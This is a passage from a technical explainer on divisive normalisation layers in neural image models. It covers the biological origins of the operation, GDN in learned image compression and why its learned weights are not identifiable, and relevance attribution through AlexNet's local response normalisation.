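# Interpreting learned divisive-normalisation layers in neural image models

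## What divisive normalisation is and what it means to read a layer

Divisive normalisation (DN) divides the response of each unit in a network by a constant plus a weighted sum of the activity of other units. A unit can be a neuron in the brain or an element of an artificial neural network. Neuroscientists developed DN around 1990 to describe cells in the visual cortex, and engineers later built it into artificial networks that compress images, classify them or estimate their quality. In many of these networks, training sets the weights in the sum along with the network's other weights.

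The DN formula came from biology, so every number in it has an intended meaning, such as how strongly one unit suppresses another. The numbers in a standard convolutional network, which passes an image through layers of small learned filters, have no such intended meanings, and researchers often describe DN networks as more transparent. But the formula does not guarantee that training will produce meaningful values, so researchers still have to check whether a person can interpret what a layer has learned.

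### The equation

A common form of DN, for unit $i$, is

$$y_i = \frac{x_i}{\beta_i + \sum_j \gamma_{ij}\,|x_j|}$$

Here $x_i$ is unit $i$'s drive, its response before normalisation, which is usually the output of a linear filter, and $y_i$ is its response after normalisation. The semi-saturation constant $\beta_i$ is positive. The sum runs over the normalisation pool, the set of units whose activity appears in the denominator, which normally includes unit $i$ itself. The non-negative pool weight $\gamma_{ij}$ sets how strongly unit $j$ suppresses unit $i$.

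Papers use different symbols and exponents. Heeger and Zemlianova (2020), in *A recurrent circuit implements normalization, simulating the dynamics of V1 activity*, set negative drives in the numerator to zero, then square the drives in both the numerator and the denominator. They collect the pool weights in a matrix $W$. Image networks usually normalise across channels (a channel is the set of responses that one filter gives over the whole image), so this matrix grows quickly with the number of channels. If each of 128 channels can suppress every channel, including itself, the layer has 16,384 pool weights and 128 constants.

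The semi-saturation constant $\beta$ gets its name from the case where only one unit is active and its weight on itself is 1. Then $y = x/(\beta + x)$, which approaches 1 as the drive $x$ grows and reaches half of that when $x = \beta$. When $\beta$ is large compared with the pool's activity, the denominator hardly changes from image to image, so the layer is almost linear.

With a neighbour in the pool, a unit's response also depends on the neighbour's activity. For a unit with drive 2, a constant of 1 and pool weights of 1, the response is 2/(1 + 2), or 0.67, when the neighbour is silent, and 2/(1 + 2 + 5), or 0.25, when the neighbour's activity is 5. The active neighbour has the same effect as raising the constant from 1 to 6, so the unit follows the curve $x/(6 + x)$ instead of $x/(1 + x)$. Any other level of neighbouring activity would give another curve. One graph fully describes a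 pointwise nonlinearity, which acts on each unit alone, but *Parametric PerceptNet* (Vila-Tomás, Hernández-Cámara and colleagues, 2024) describes the responses under DN as "not a single curve but multiple curves". In the 128-channel layer, there is a curve for every combination of the other 127 activities.

### Cells in the visual cortex

Signals from the eye travel from the retina to the lateral geniculate nucleus (LGN), a relay in the thalamus, and then to the primary visual cortex (V1). Each cell along this route has a receptive field, which specifies the feature the cell prefers and how it weights and sums its input across space (Iyer and Burge, 2019). Cells in the retina and LGN have centre-surround fields, in which light in a small disc excites the cell and light in the surrounding ring inhibits it, or the reverse. Modellers write such a field as a narrow bell curve minus a wider one.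 Many V1 cells prefer stripes of a certain width and orientation, and the usual model for them is the Gabor filter, a striped wave that fades with distance from its centre. A few numbers describe a Gabor filter completely: its position, size, orientation, phase and spatial frequency (the number of stripes per degree of the visual field).

Experimenters test these cells with gratings, patterns of parallel light and dark bars, and vary the contrast between the bars. They can also show gratings to people to measure the contrast sensitivity function, a curve showing how faint a grating an observer can detect at each spatial frequency. Sensitivity is highest for bars of medium width. Vila-Tomás and colleagues treat this curve as equivalent to a layer of centre-surround cells, so they can use measurements of human vision to constrain one layer of a model.

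Before DN, the standard account of V1 (the striate cortex) was that cells filter the image linearly and then apply a simple nonlinearity. One type of cell cut off negative outputs, and another summed the squared outputs of several filters. In *Normalization of cell responses in cat striate cortex*, Heeger (1992) argued that this account did not fully explain the recordings, and added mutual inhibition between the cells to make each response relative to the contrast of the stimulus.

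Saturation was one of the facts to explain. As the contrast of a grating rises, a V1 cell's response levels off. A ceiling on each cell's firing rate would produce that too, but Heeger and Zemlianova list a detail that rules out such a ceiling as the whole explanation. The response to a non-preferred orientation is a scaled-down copy of the response to the preferred one, and it levels off at the same contrast, well below the firing rate the cell can reach. DN predicts this. If the contrast is $c$, the filter's drive is $wc$, where $w$ depends on how well the grating fits the filter, and the pool's total is $Pc$. The response is then

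$$\frac{wc}{\beta + Pc}$$

and it reaches half its maximum at $c = \beta/P$. The fit $w$ has dropped out.

*Effect of Cross-Orientation Normalization on Different Neural Measures* describes cross-orientation suppression, in which a grating at right angles to a cell's preferred orientation produces little or no response on its own but weakens the response to a preferred grating underneath it. This happens in the worked example above, where the second grating adds nothing to the numerator but a good deal to the denominator. Hadji and Wildes (2018), in *What Do We Understand About Convolutional Networks?*, point out that no combination of filtering and rectification can reproduce this effect, and that the responses of a network with only those two steps would also keep growing as contrast rises.

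People show a related effect called masking, in which a pattern is harder to see on top of another, especially a similar one. *Neural correlates of perceptual similarity masking in primate V1* includes a DN model of cells tuned to twelve orientations, 15 degrees apart, which qualitatively matches recordings of the effect. Since different stimuli suppress a cell by different amounts, Heeger and Zemlianova infer that normalisation is "tuned", with the pool weights setting the tuning. Vision science therefore leads us to expect that a readable weight matrix will have large weights between units with similar orientation, frequency and position, and that the weights will fall as the units become less alike.

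The same formula can also be derived from image statistics alone. Edges continue and textures repeat in natural images, so where one filter responds strongly, its neighbours tend to as well. *Integrating Flexible Normalization into Mid-Level Representations of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018) starts from the premise that normalisation removes such dependencies, which linear and pointwise steps cannot. Hadji and Wildes find that a change of variable turns a formula others derived from image statistics into the one that fits neurons, apart from a square root. A large pool weight may therefore mean that two filters are often active together in photographs, whether or not the corresponding cells in a brain suppress each other.

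### Other nonlinear and normalising layers

The most common nonlinearity in image networks is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. It has no learned parameters and no normalisation pool. Its output also has no upper limit, so activities "simply scale up" when the input is unusually large (*Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors*, 2012).

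AlexNet, the 2012 classification network that made deep learning the standard approach in computer vision, followed its ReLUs with a fixed form of DN, local response normalisation:

$$b_i = \frac{a_i}{\left(2 + 10^{-4}\sum_j a_j^2\right)^{0.75}}$$

The sum covers five adjacent channels at the same position in the image. *Lecture Notes* (2023) describes the layer as non-trainable, since people choose all of its constants beforehand. The order of the channels is also arbitrary, so before training, the channels in a pool are adjacent only in their numbering. The constants make the division weak at ordinary activity levels. The bracket starts at 2 and doubles when all five channels reach an activity of about 63. Far below that level, the layer divides everything by nearly the same number, about 1.7. *Correspondence of Deep Neural Networks and the Brain for Visual Textures* (2018) calls the operation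 only "loosely related" to cross-orientation suppression.

Batch normalisation subtracts a unit's mean and divides by its standard deviation, both computed over a batch of training images. After training, the network uses fixed values for both, so each unit has a fixed scale and shift. Ba, Kiros and Hinton (2016) note in *Layer Normalization* that this amounts to writing the original network with different parameters. Their own method, layer normalisation, computes the mean and standard deviation over all the units of a layer for one input, so units do depend on each other at test time. But all the units share the same two statistics, and the only parameters the layer learns are a gain and a bias for each unit, which don't show which units suppress which.

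Ren, Liao and colleagues (2016), in *Normalizing the Normalizers*, treated batch and layer normalisation as special cases of DN that use different pools and a semi-saturation constant of zero. They also plotted the response curves of a two-unit layer with DN and a ReLU. Changing the constant took a unit's curve from nearly linear to heavily saturated, and changing the other unit's input also altered the curve. Their version of DN pools over a local window with equal weights, and they picked the constant by trying a few values. *Inhibitory normalization of error signals improves learning in neural circuits* (2026) makes a related connection, describing a network that approximates layer normalisation with a separate population of inhibitory units that act by division.

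| Layer | What it divides by | What training sets | One curve per unit after training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | nothing | nothing | yes |
| Batch normalisation | the unit's own spread over training images | a gain and a bias per unit | yes, a straight line |
| Layer normalisation | the spread of all units in the layer, for this input | a gain and a bias per unit | no |
| Local response normalisation | a power of a constant plus the squares of five adjacent channels | nothing | no |
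| DN with learned weights | a constant plus a weighted sum over the pool | a constant per unit and a weight per pair | no |

Only the last row offers a matrix of pairwise values to read.

### Image quality databases

Some DN networks learn their weights from human judgements. An image quality database, such as TID2008, contains pictures with distortions such as blur, noise or compression errors, along with people's ratings of them. A picture's average rating is its mean opinion score. A modeller feeds the original and distorted versions of a picture through the network and computes a distance between the two sets of responses. If the network resembles human vision, large distances should correspond to low scores.

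The usual measure of agreement is the Pearson correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely the points follow a straight line. Vila-Tomás and colleagues report negative values because a higher distance goes with a lower opinion, so in their work −0.9 indicates better agreement than −0.5.

Correlation with human ratings only loosely constrains the inside of a network. Multiplying every distance by 10 leaves the correlation unchanged, so the ratings cannot fix the overall scale of the output. They also do not determine which layer does what, and training can spread a function such as colour analysis over several layers. Vila-Tomás and colleagues call this feature spreading, and they say that a high correlation with a rated database does not mean that somebody has understood image quality.

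### Four meanings of "interpreting" a layer

Interpreting a layer can mean quite different things. The most direct approach is to read its parameters by looking at the trained constants and pool weights and stating what they mean. This requires no images, but the parameters must be identifiable, meaning that the data and the training goal fix their values. Pool weights are often not identifiable, because a change in the scale of the filters can cancel a change in the weights.

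Even a well-determined pool weight is not the same thing as an effect. In the two-unit example the weight from the neighbour is 1 throughout. The neighbour's influence is the derivative of the response with respect to the neighbour's activity, one entry in the layer's Jacobian (the matrix of all such derivatives), and it equals

$$-\frac{2}{(1 + 2 + x_2)^2}$$

where $x_2$ is the neighbour's activity. When the neighbour is just starting to respond, this is −0.22. At activity 5 it is −0.03, a seventh as much. Somebody who reads the weight learns the rule but still needs the image to know how much suppression took place.

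A physiologist would read a layer by plotting a unit's responses to chosen stimuli, such as gratings of varying contrast shown with and without a mask. This works even when no one can interpret the network's weights, but each plot covers only one state of the rest of the pool.

Attribution splits a network's output for a single image among the inputs, typically pixels, to show what the output depended on. Division makes this difficult because the effects of removing each input need not add up to the output. Suppose the response is 0.25, with drive 2 and neighbour activity 5. Removing the drive lowers the response to zero, a contribution of 0.25. Removing the neighbour activity raises it to 0.67, a contribution of −0.42. The two contributions add up to −0.17 rather than 0.25, so an attribution method needs a further rule for sharing out the interaction, and different rules give different attributions.

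Finally, a researcher can test the layer's predictions on people or neurons. *Suppression and facilitation of human neural responses* uses the simplest version of DN, an excitatory drive divided by the sum of a suppressive drive and a constant, and finds a good qualitative match with how human perception changes with the size and contrast of a stimulus. The parameters of that model came from known properties of cortical cells. When the parameters are learned instead, a match is evidence about the fitted model as a whole, but it doesn't show whether any single weight corresponds to suppression between two cells in a brain.

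## Generalised divisive normalisation in image compression networks

In generalised divisive normalisation (GDN), every channel can suppress every other channel, and training sets a separate pool weight for each pair. Engineers have used it mainly in networks that compress images. The weights are hard to interpret, partly because two networks with very different weights can compute exactly the same function.

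### A statistical model of photographs

Ballé, Laparra and Simoncelli (2015), in *Density Modeling of Images Using a Generalized Normalization Transformation*, introduced GDN to estimate how probable any small patch of a photograph is. They looked for a function that turns patches into data with a simple, known distribution, the standard normal, in which each component follows a bell curve and is independent of the rest. If $g$ is such a function, the probability density of a patch $s$ is

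$$p(s) = \left|\det \frac{\partial g}{\partial s}\right|\,\mathcal{N}(g(s))$$

where $\mathcal{N}$ is the standard normal density and the determinant corrects for how much $g$ stretches or squeezes the space around $s$. Training brings the transformed patches as close to the standard normal as possible, which amounts to maximising the probability of the training images under the model.

The function first applies a matrix of linear filters, $x = Hs$, and then divides each drive by a power of $D_i$, the constant plus the pool's weighted activity:

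$$y_i = x_i \,/\, D_i^{\,\varepsilon_i}, \qquad D_i = \beta_i + \sum_j \gamma_{ij}\,|x_j|^{\alpha_{ij}}$$

With $N$ pixels and $N$ filters, the matrices $H$, $\gamma$ and $\alpha$ have $N^2$ entries each, and the vectors $\beta$ and $\varepsilon$ have $N$ each, for a total of $2N + 3N^2$ parameters. For patches of 16 × 16 pixels, the total is 197,120. In their patch experiments, Ballé and his co-authors reduced this to 131,840 by sharing a single value within each column of $\alpha$.

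The filters, constants and pool weights have the same roles as in the plain DN equation. The exponent $\alpha_{ij}$ sets how fast channel $j$'s suppression of channel $i$ grows with channel $j$'s activity, and $\varepsilon_i$ sets how strongly the whole pool acts. Together, the exponents control how often extreme values occur in the output. The product $\alpha_{ii}\varepsilon_i$ cannot exceed 1. If it did, a unit's response would eventually fall as its own drive rose, making it impossible to recover the input from the output.

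Several older models are special cases of GDN with a recognisable $\gamma$. If only the diagonal entries are above zero, each channel has its own pointwise curve and is unaffected by the others. If all the entries are equal, and the constants and exponents are also the same across channels, every channel shares one scaling factor. If the matrix consists of blocks, each channel is normalised only by the channels in its group. A trained matrix that looked like one of these would be easy to interpret. However, Ballé and colleagues report that their fitted parameters "do not resemble any of these special cases". They did not publish a picture of the matrix, though they expected its detailed structure to help reveal new statistical properties of images.

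The extra freedom improved the model. GDN reduced the distance from a normal distribution by 2.43 nats per pixel (a nat is about 1.44 bits), compared with 2.04 for the diagonal version and 2.11 for the version with one shared factor. A test on pairs of filter responses helps explain the gain. Responses at nearby points in a photograph depend strongly on each other, while responses far apart are almost independent. The shared-factor model fitted only the nearby pairs and the diagonal model only the distant ones, but GDN fitted both. The pool weights as a whole therefore capture real dependencies in photographs, even though they show no familiar pattern.

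### GDN in a codec

An image codec consists of an encoder, which turns an image into a short string of bits, and a decoder, which turns the bits back into an image. Ballé, Laparra and Simoncelli (2016) built both from neural networks in *End-to-End Optimized Image Compression*. The encoder computes numbers from the image, rounds them to integers and stores them with a lossless code. Training minimises $R + \lambda D$, where $R$ is the number of bits, $D$ is the squared error between the original and decoded pixels, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. This objective has no term for suppression or human vision.

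The encoder has three stages, each with a convolution, a reduction in resolution and a GDN layer. Since extreme values matter less for compression than for density modelling, the group fixed the exponents at 2 and ½:

$$y_i = \frac{x_i}{\sqrt{\beta_i + \sum_j \gamma_{ij}\,x_j^2}}$$

The pool covers all the channels at one position in the image. A layer with 128 channels has 16,512 parameters, counting both pool weights and constants. The decoder has three layers that approximately invert the normalisation. They multiply by the square root instead of dividing by it, and have their own learned parameters. The codec gave smaller errors than JPEG and JPEG 2000 at the same file size for most test images.

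*Efficient Nonlinear Transforms for Lossy Image Compression* (Ballé, 2018) later compared GDN with pointwise nonlinearities in otherwise identical networks. GDN added less than 2% to the number of parameters and improved the peak signal-to-noise ratio, a standard measure of pixel accuracy, by 0.6 to 0.7 decibels at the highest bit rate. At about 0.9 bits per pixel, a GDN network with 128 filters per layer matched a network with 192 filters and leaky ReLUs (which shrink negative values instead of removing them). At low bit rates the differences disappeared. Ballé's explanation is that GDN gives a network more capacity to approximate the best possible transform, and that at low bit rates every version has enough capacity. Good compression at those rates therefore doesn't show that a network needs division.

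### Different weights, same function

Suppose somebody multiplies filter $i$, including its bias, by a positive number $c_i$, so that its drive becomes $c_i x_i$. They then multiply $\beta_i$ by $c_i^2$ and each $\gamma_{ij}$ by $c_i^2/c_j^2$. The new denominator is

$$\sqrt{c_i^2\beta_i + \sum_j \frac{c_i^2}{c_j^2}\,\gamma_{ij}\,c_j^2x_j^2} \;=\; c_i\sqrt{\beta_i + \sum_j \gamma_{ij}\,x_j^2}$$

The factor $c_i$ cancels with the one in the numerator, so $y_i$ is unchanged for any image. The table shows this for a two-channel layer with $c_1 = 1$ and $c_2 = 10$.

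| | Original layer | Rescaled layer |
|---|---|---|
| Constants $\beta_1$, $\beta_2$ | 1, 1 | 1, 100 |
| Weight of each channel on itself | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| Weight of channel 2 on channel 1 ($\gamma_{12}$) | 0.5 | 0.005 |
| Weight of channel 1 on channel 2 ($\gamma_{21}$) | 0.5 | 50 |
| Drives for one image | 2, 1 | 2, 10 |
| Responses for that image | 1.07, 0.53 | 1.07, 0.53 |

The two channels seem to suppress each other equally in the original layer, but in the rescaled layer channel 1 seems to suppress channel 2 ten thousand times as strongly as the reverse. The bit count and the pixel error depend only on the responses, so no amount of training data can distinguish the two versions, and the off-diagonal weights are not identifiable.

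The change preserves some properties of the matrix. Zeros stay zero, and the product $\gamma_{12}\gamma_{21}$ is 0.25 in both versions. If the weights between two channels are zero in both directions, we can still conclude that neither channel suppresses the other directly. However, comparing the sizes of two weights doesn't establish which channel suppresses the other more.

Ballé and colleagues removed this "scaling ambiguity" from their 2016 codec. After each training step, they divided every filter by the square root of the sum of its squared coefficients, so that all filters had the same length. They also forced the matrix to be symmetric. These constraints stop the weights from drifting, but they limit what a reader can learn from the weights. The group imposed symmetry to simplify the formula, so equal suppression in both directions is not evidence about photographs. Filters of equal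 length can also respond with very different strengths. Photographs have much more power at low spatial frequencies than at high ones, so a filter for broad patterns will usually produce larger outputs than a filter for fine detail. The same pool weight then has a larger effect on the denominator when it applies to the broad-pattern filter.

Later software does not always include these constraints. The GDN layer in CompressAI, a compression library from InterDigital, keeps the weights non-negative but does not make the matrix symmetric or rescale the filters that feed into the layer.

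Shin, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Expanded Adaptive Scaling Normalization for End to End Image Compression*, point out a second freedom, which involves the constant. The formula can also take the form

$$y_i = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\beta_i}}\cdot\frac{x_i}{\sqrt{1 + \sum_j (\gamma_{ij}/\beta_i)\,x_j^2}}$$

and the next convolution can absorb the factor $1/\sqrt{\beta_i}$. For example, multiplying $\beta_i$ and the whole of row $i$ by 4 halves the response, and doubling the next layer's weights on that channel restores the original function. This changes even the diagonal entries, which the first kind of rescaling left alone. The last GDN layer in the 2016 encoder is an exception, because its outputs go straight to rounding, and halving a number before rounding changes the result.

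The order of the channels is arbitrary, so even a matrix with a clear block structure can look like noise until the reader sorts the channels, for instance by the orientation and frequency of their filters.

### Weights, contributions and influence

Both kinds of rescaling cancel out of the quantity

$$\frac{\gamma_{ij}\,\overline{x_j^2}}{\beta_i}$$

where the bar means an average over many images and positions. This compares channel $j$'s typical contribution to the denominator with the constant. Suppose the constant is 1. A channel with a weight of 5 and an average squared activity of 0.01 contributes 0.05, while a channel with a weight of 0.1 and an average squared activity of 20 contributes 2. The second channel has one-fiftieth of the weight but forty times the contribution. If all the contributions to a unit are far below 1 at nearly every position, the unit is almost linear, however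 large its weights look. Researchers who fitted a DN model to neurons in monkey visual cortex measured averaged pool inputs for a similar reason.

A channel's average contribution can be small even if it contributes a lot at a few positions. Suppose a channel is silent at 999 positions out of 1,000 and has a squared activity of 100 at the other one. Its average squared activity is 0.1, so with a weight of 5 it contributes 0.5 on average. At the one active position, however, it contributes 500, which divides the response by about 22 if nothing else in the pool is active. Filter responses to photographs tend to be small most of the time and occasionally very large, so a reader needs the spread of the contributions as well as the average.

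Some channels may carry no information. Ballé found that at low bit rates, many filters in the encoder's last layer ended up producing the same value for every image. A pool weight on such a channel would only add a fixed amount to the constant.

As in the plain DN equation, one channel's influence on another also varies from image to image. For two different channels $i$ and $k$, the entry in the layer's Jacobian is

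$$\frac{\partial y_i}{\partial x_k} = -\frac{\gamma_{ik}\,x_i\,x_k}{\left(\beta_i + \sum_j \gamma_{ij}x_j^2\right)^{3/2}}$$

With squares in the pool, a neighbour's influence first grows and then shrinks as the neighbour becomes more active. In the original layer from the table, with channel 1's drive held at 2, channel 2's influence on channel 1 is zero when channel 2 has zero drive. It reaches −0.18 when channel 2's drive is about 1.7 and shrinks to −0.03 when that drive is 10. If channel 1's drive changes sign, so does the influence.

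Stacking layers also makes them harder to interpret, because a pixel's influence on the encoder's output is a product of filter matrices and Jacobians from all three stages, and each Jacobian changes with the image. A pool weight in the first stage can therefore have a large effect on the output for one photograph and almost none for another.

### What the exponents mean

The squares and the square root take time to compute, so Johnston, Eban and colleagues (2019) set both exponents to 1 in *Computationally Efficient Neural Image Compression*. This turns GDN into the plain DN equation with absolute values in the pool. They plotted picture quality against file size for both versions on the Kodak images, a standard test set of 24 photographs, and the curves overlapped along their whole length. The simpler version cut the time spent on GDN by 21.4% and made the whole model 2.7% faster.

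The version with squares suppresses more when activity is concentrated in one channel than when the same total is spread over many. Suppose that all the weights are 1 and the constant is negligible. Ten channels with an activity of 1 each give a denominator of √10, or about 3.2, with squares and 10 without. One channel with an activity of 10 gives 10 in both versions. This difference between the versions might matter to a vision scientist, but the compression results do not favour either one. Exponents of 2 and ½ in a working codec therefore reflect a design choice and are not evidence that compressing photographs requires squares.

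The finding is limited because Johnston and colleagues changed how neighbours combine but left saturation in place. The two exponents multiply to 1 in both versions, so a unit that is active alone still levels off at a fixed value as its drive grows. The rest of the network could also adapt to the new exponents during training, so equal compression does not mean that the two networks work the same way internally. Pool weights are not comparable across the two versions either. Without the squares, the rescaling factor is $c_i/c_j$, and the off-diagonal weights in the example would become 0.05 and 5 instead of 0.005 and 50.

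The simpler form has become common. Both exponents default to 1 in TensorFlow's *tfc.layers.GDN*, another widely available version of the layer, according to its documentation.

Compression performance also does not seem to depend on the decoder's inverse layer undoing the encoder's division. The layer is designed to do this by multiplying, but Shin and colleagues measured the same performance after replacing it with ordinary GDN, which makes the decoder divide as well.

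### Zeros and starting values

Zeros are the safest entries to read, since neither kind of rescaling changes them, but some can be by-products of training. The pool weights must not become negative, and a simple way to ensure this is to store a number $\nu$ and use its square as the weight, $\gamma = \nu^2$. Gradient descent changes $\nu$ in proportion to

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \nu} = 2\nu\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial \gamma}$$

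where $L$ is the loss. If $\nu$ is ever exactly zero, this gradient is zero as well, and the weight stays where it is even if increasing it would improve compression. Ballé warned that parameters can get "stuck" at zero in this way. Training the weights directly is not a good alternative, because the derivatives can grow without limit when the constants and weights approach zero, which makes training unstable. His solution was to use

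$$\gamma = \max(\nu, \epsilon)^2 - \epsilon^2$$

with $\epsilon = 2^{-18}$. A weight of zero now corresponds to $\nu = \epsilon$, where the gradient is tiny but can still move the weight.

Both InterDigital and TensorFlow start the matrix with 0.1 on the diagonal and zero everywhere else, so each channel is at first normalised only by its own value. If a trained matrix has large diagonal entries and small ones elsewhere, the photographs may contain few dependencies for the layer to remove, or training may not have moved the weights far from their starting values. A researcher could help separate these explanations by training the same network from several starting matrices and comparing the contributions, which do not depend on the scale of the filters.

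### Whether codecs still use GDN

GDN was for years one of the most common nonlinearities in learned compression, but researchers have found replacements that compress better. *ELIC* (He et al., 2022) replaced every GDN layer in two existing codecs with residual blocks, which use a few convolutions to compute a correction and add it to their input. At equal quality, the first codec needed 8.2% more bits than BPG, a conventional codec, when it used GDN, 5.7% more with one block in place of each layer, and 2.9% fewer with three. The second needed 5.0% fewer bits than BPG with GDN and 13.6% fewer with three blocks. A single block was about as fast as GDN.

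Residual blocks can use neighbouring positions in the image, which GDN in these codecs cannot, so the group also tested blocks restricted to one position. Three of these still beat GDN in both codecs. When the group stacked GDN layers instead, training became unstable and failed. The results fit Ballé's view of GDN as a compact way to add capacity. They also show that a network can get that capacity from ordinary convolutions, without pool weights.

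The field has since moved towards larger designs. *End-to-End Learned Image Coding* (Lu, Shi and Ma, 2026) lists fifteen representative codecs from 2017 to 2026. The early ones are plain convolutional networks, and later ones add attention, state-space models (which process an image as a sequence) or several levels of encoded representation. Such codecs can still contain GDN in some layers. According to *Survey on Visual Signal Coding and Processing with Generative Models* (2024), JPEG AI, an international standard for learned compression, builds its main transforms from residual blocks, attention blocks and activation layers.

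GDN remains in use in smaller networks. *Zero-shot Denoising via Neural Compression* (2025) removes noise from images with a compression network, whose convolutional version uses GDN and has 128 channels in most layers. Two other papers adapt GDN to programmable chips. *Lightweight Embedded FPGA Deployment of Learned Image Compression* (2025) presents a custom circuit for the version of GDN with squares. It calls the layer essential for reducing dependencies between activations, but notes that other chip designs replace it with ReLU. *A Multi-Stage Optimization Framework for Deploying Learned Image Compression on FPGAs* (2025) uses exponents of 1 and clips the layer's inputs, because a few very large values cause serious errors in low-precision arithmetic. On such hardware the scale of the filters does matter, so two networks that are equivalent in exact arithmetic may compress differently.

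### A 2026 attempt to interpret a compression network

Mazini Rodrigues, Keriven and Maugey (2026), in *Discovering shared interpretable operations in image compression autoencoders*, investigated whether a compression network applies the same filters to every image. Before training a standard GDN codec, they replaced its GDN layers with ReLUs and removed the biases. The network's output for an image then equals the Jacobian at that image multiplied by the image, so each row of the Jacobian is a linear filter that the network applies to that image.

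This equality does not hold for GDN. A single unit with a constant of 1 and a weight of 1 on itself computes $y = x/\sqrt{1 + x^2}$. A drive of 3 gives a response of 0.95, but the derivative multiplied by the drive is only 0.095. The Jacobian describes the effect of small changes, which barely alter a saturated unit's response even when that response is large.

Mazini Rodrigues and colleagues used the simplified network to rank the encoder's 192 output features. Their ranking combined the size of each feature's Jacobian row with the size of its value, averaged over 434 images. In three networks trained for increasing quality, reconstruction stopped improving noticeably after 17, 77 and 115 features. The most important filters were the most similar from one image to the next, and they mainly picked out vertical and horizontal structure and colour.

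The group then averaged the Jacobians over many images to get one fixed matrix each for the encoder and decoder. At low bit rates, these matrices compressed the Kodak images nearly as well as the network did, and better than the discrete cosine transform, the fixed transform used in JPEG. At higher bit rates, replacing all the important features with averaged filters could reduce quality. This is good evidence that much of what the simplified network does at low bit rates is fixed linear filtering. We can learn little about GDN from it, since the network had no pool weights to interpret. The group lists the restriction to bias-free ReLU networks as a limitation.

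A researcher can describe a GDN layer image by image without removing the division. GDN multiplies each drive by a gain, $1/\sqrt{\beta_i + \sum_j \gamma_{ij}x_j^2}$, which can be computed at every position and displayed as a picture. Shin and colleagues did this for their own replacement for GDN, which also multiplies its input by a learned scaling factor. The pictures showed that the layer scaled fine detail differently in networks trained for low and high bit rates. A map of gains shows where a layer scales a channel down, but many different sets of pool weights could produce the same map.

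## Attributing a classification to pixels through local response normalisation

To find out why a network assigned an image to a class, a researcher can trace the class score back to the pixels through every layer, including any that perform division. In 2016 a research group worked out a way to do this for local response normalisation, the fixed form of divisive normalisation in AlexNet. That layer has no learned pool weights, but the division alone makes the explanation ambiguous.

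### Relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts from the network's score for one class, such as "wolf", and works backwards. It gives each unit a share of the score, called its relevance, and divides that share among the units that feed into it, until every pixel has a relevance. The analyst displays the pixel relevances as a heatmap. Positive relevance is evidence for the class and negative relevance is evidence against it. The relevances in each layer should add up to the original score, a property called conservation.

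For a unit $j$ that computes a weighted sum, input $i$ contributes $z_{ij} = w_{ij}x_i$, its weight times its activity. The basic rule divides the unit's relevance $R_j$ in proportion to these contributions:

$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{z_{ij}}{z_j + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(z_j)}\,R_j, \qquad z_j = \sum_i z_{ij}$$

If two inputs contribute 3 and −1 to a unit with relevance 2, they receive 3 and −1 when the stabiliser $\epsilon$ is zero. A positive $\epsilon$ limits the values the inputs receive when their contributions nearly cancel. With contributions of 5 and −4.9 and a relevance of 1, the inputs would receive 50 and −49 without it. Setting $\epsilon$ to 1 reduces these to about 4.545 and −4.455, but they add up to only 0.09, so most of the relevance is lost.

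A second rule handles positive and negative contributions separately, giving the positive ones $1+\beta$ times the unit's relevance and the negative ones $-\beta$ times. The analyst sets this $\beta$, which is not a semi-saturation constant. With $\beta = 1$, the inputs that contributed 3 and −1 receive 4 and −2. With $\beta = 0$, they receive 2 and 0.

### A rule for the divisor

Both rules need contributions that add up. Binder, Montavon and colleagues (2016), in *Layer-wise Relevance Propagation for Neural Networks with Local Renormalization Layers*, wrote the normalised response as

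$$y_k = \frac{x_k}{\left(1 + b\sum_i x_i^2\right)^c}$$

where the sum includes unit $k$ itself. A neighbour's activity appears only in the denominator, so it adds nothing to the response and the rules have no contribution to work with. The simplest solution is to treat the divisor as a fixed number for the image at hand. All the relevance then goes to unit $k$, and the neighbours get none even though they weakened the response. The group used this as its baseline.

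Their alternative was a first-order Taylor expansion, which replaces a curved function with a straight-line approximation around a chosen point. The approximation is a sum with one term per input, so it can be divided up. The result depends on the chosen point, and there were two obvious candidates: the layer's actual input, and the same input with every unit except $k$ set to zero. The derivative with respect to a neighbour $j$ is

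$$\frac{\partial y_k}{\partial x_j} = -2bc\,\frac{x_k x_j}{\left(1 + b\sum_i x_i^2\right)^{c+1}}$$

and it contains $x_j$ as a factor. At the second point $x_j$ is zero, so the derivative is zero too, and no neighbour receives any relevance however active it really is. Binder and colleagues therefore took the derivatives at the actual input and used them to estimate how the response would change if the neighbours fell silent. Rearranging gives

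$$y_k \approx \frac{x_k}{(1 + b x_k^2)^c} \;-\; 2bc\sum_{j \neq k}\frac{x_k x_j^2}{\left(1 + b\sum_i x_i^2\right)^{c+1}}$$

The first term is the response unit $k$ would have on its own, and each of the others is a deduction for one neighbour.

With $b = c = 1$ and two units that each have an activity of 1, the true response is 1/3, or 0.333. The formula gives 0.5 for the unit itself and −2/9, or −0.222, for the neighbour. These add up to 0.278, a sixth less than the true value.

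The approximation gets much worse when suppression is strong. If the neighbour's activity rises to 10, the true response falls to 0.01, but the deduction shrinks to −0.02 and the formula gives 0.48. The formula attributes almost none of the suppression to the neighbour that caused it, because the response curve is nearly flat at that point. This should rarely matter with AlexNet's constants. If all five units in a pool have an activity of 10, each neighbour's deduction is less than 1% of the response.

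Other attribution methods give different results for the same two units. Gradient × input multiplies each input by the output's derivative with respect to that input. Shapley values switch the inputs on one at a time, in every possible order, and average the change each input makes.

| Treatment | Unit itself | Neighbour | Sum (true response 0.333) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divisor held constant | 0.333 | 0 | 0.333 |
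| Taylor, only unit $k$ active | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Taylor, actual input | 0.5 | −0.222 | 0.278 |
| Gradient × input | 0.111 | −0.222 | −0.111 |
| Shapley values | 0.417 | −0.083 | 0.333 |

The layer's formula, constants and inputs are the same in every row, so the differences in the neighbour's attribution come from how the analyst treats the divisor. Requiring the attributions to sum to the true response doesn't identify a single correct treatment, because two of the treatments meet this requirement but give the neighbour different attributions.

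### Replacing pixels in order of relevance

Binder and colleagues compared the constant divisor with their Taylor formula by replacing pixels with random colours, starting with those the heatmap ranked most relevant, and recording the class score as they went. If the highest-ranked pixels do matter to the classification, the score drops quickly and the area under the score curve is small.

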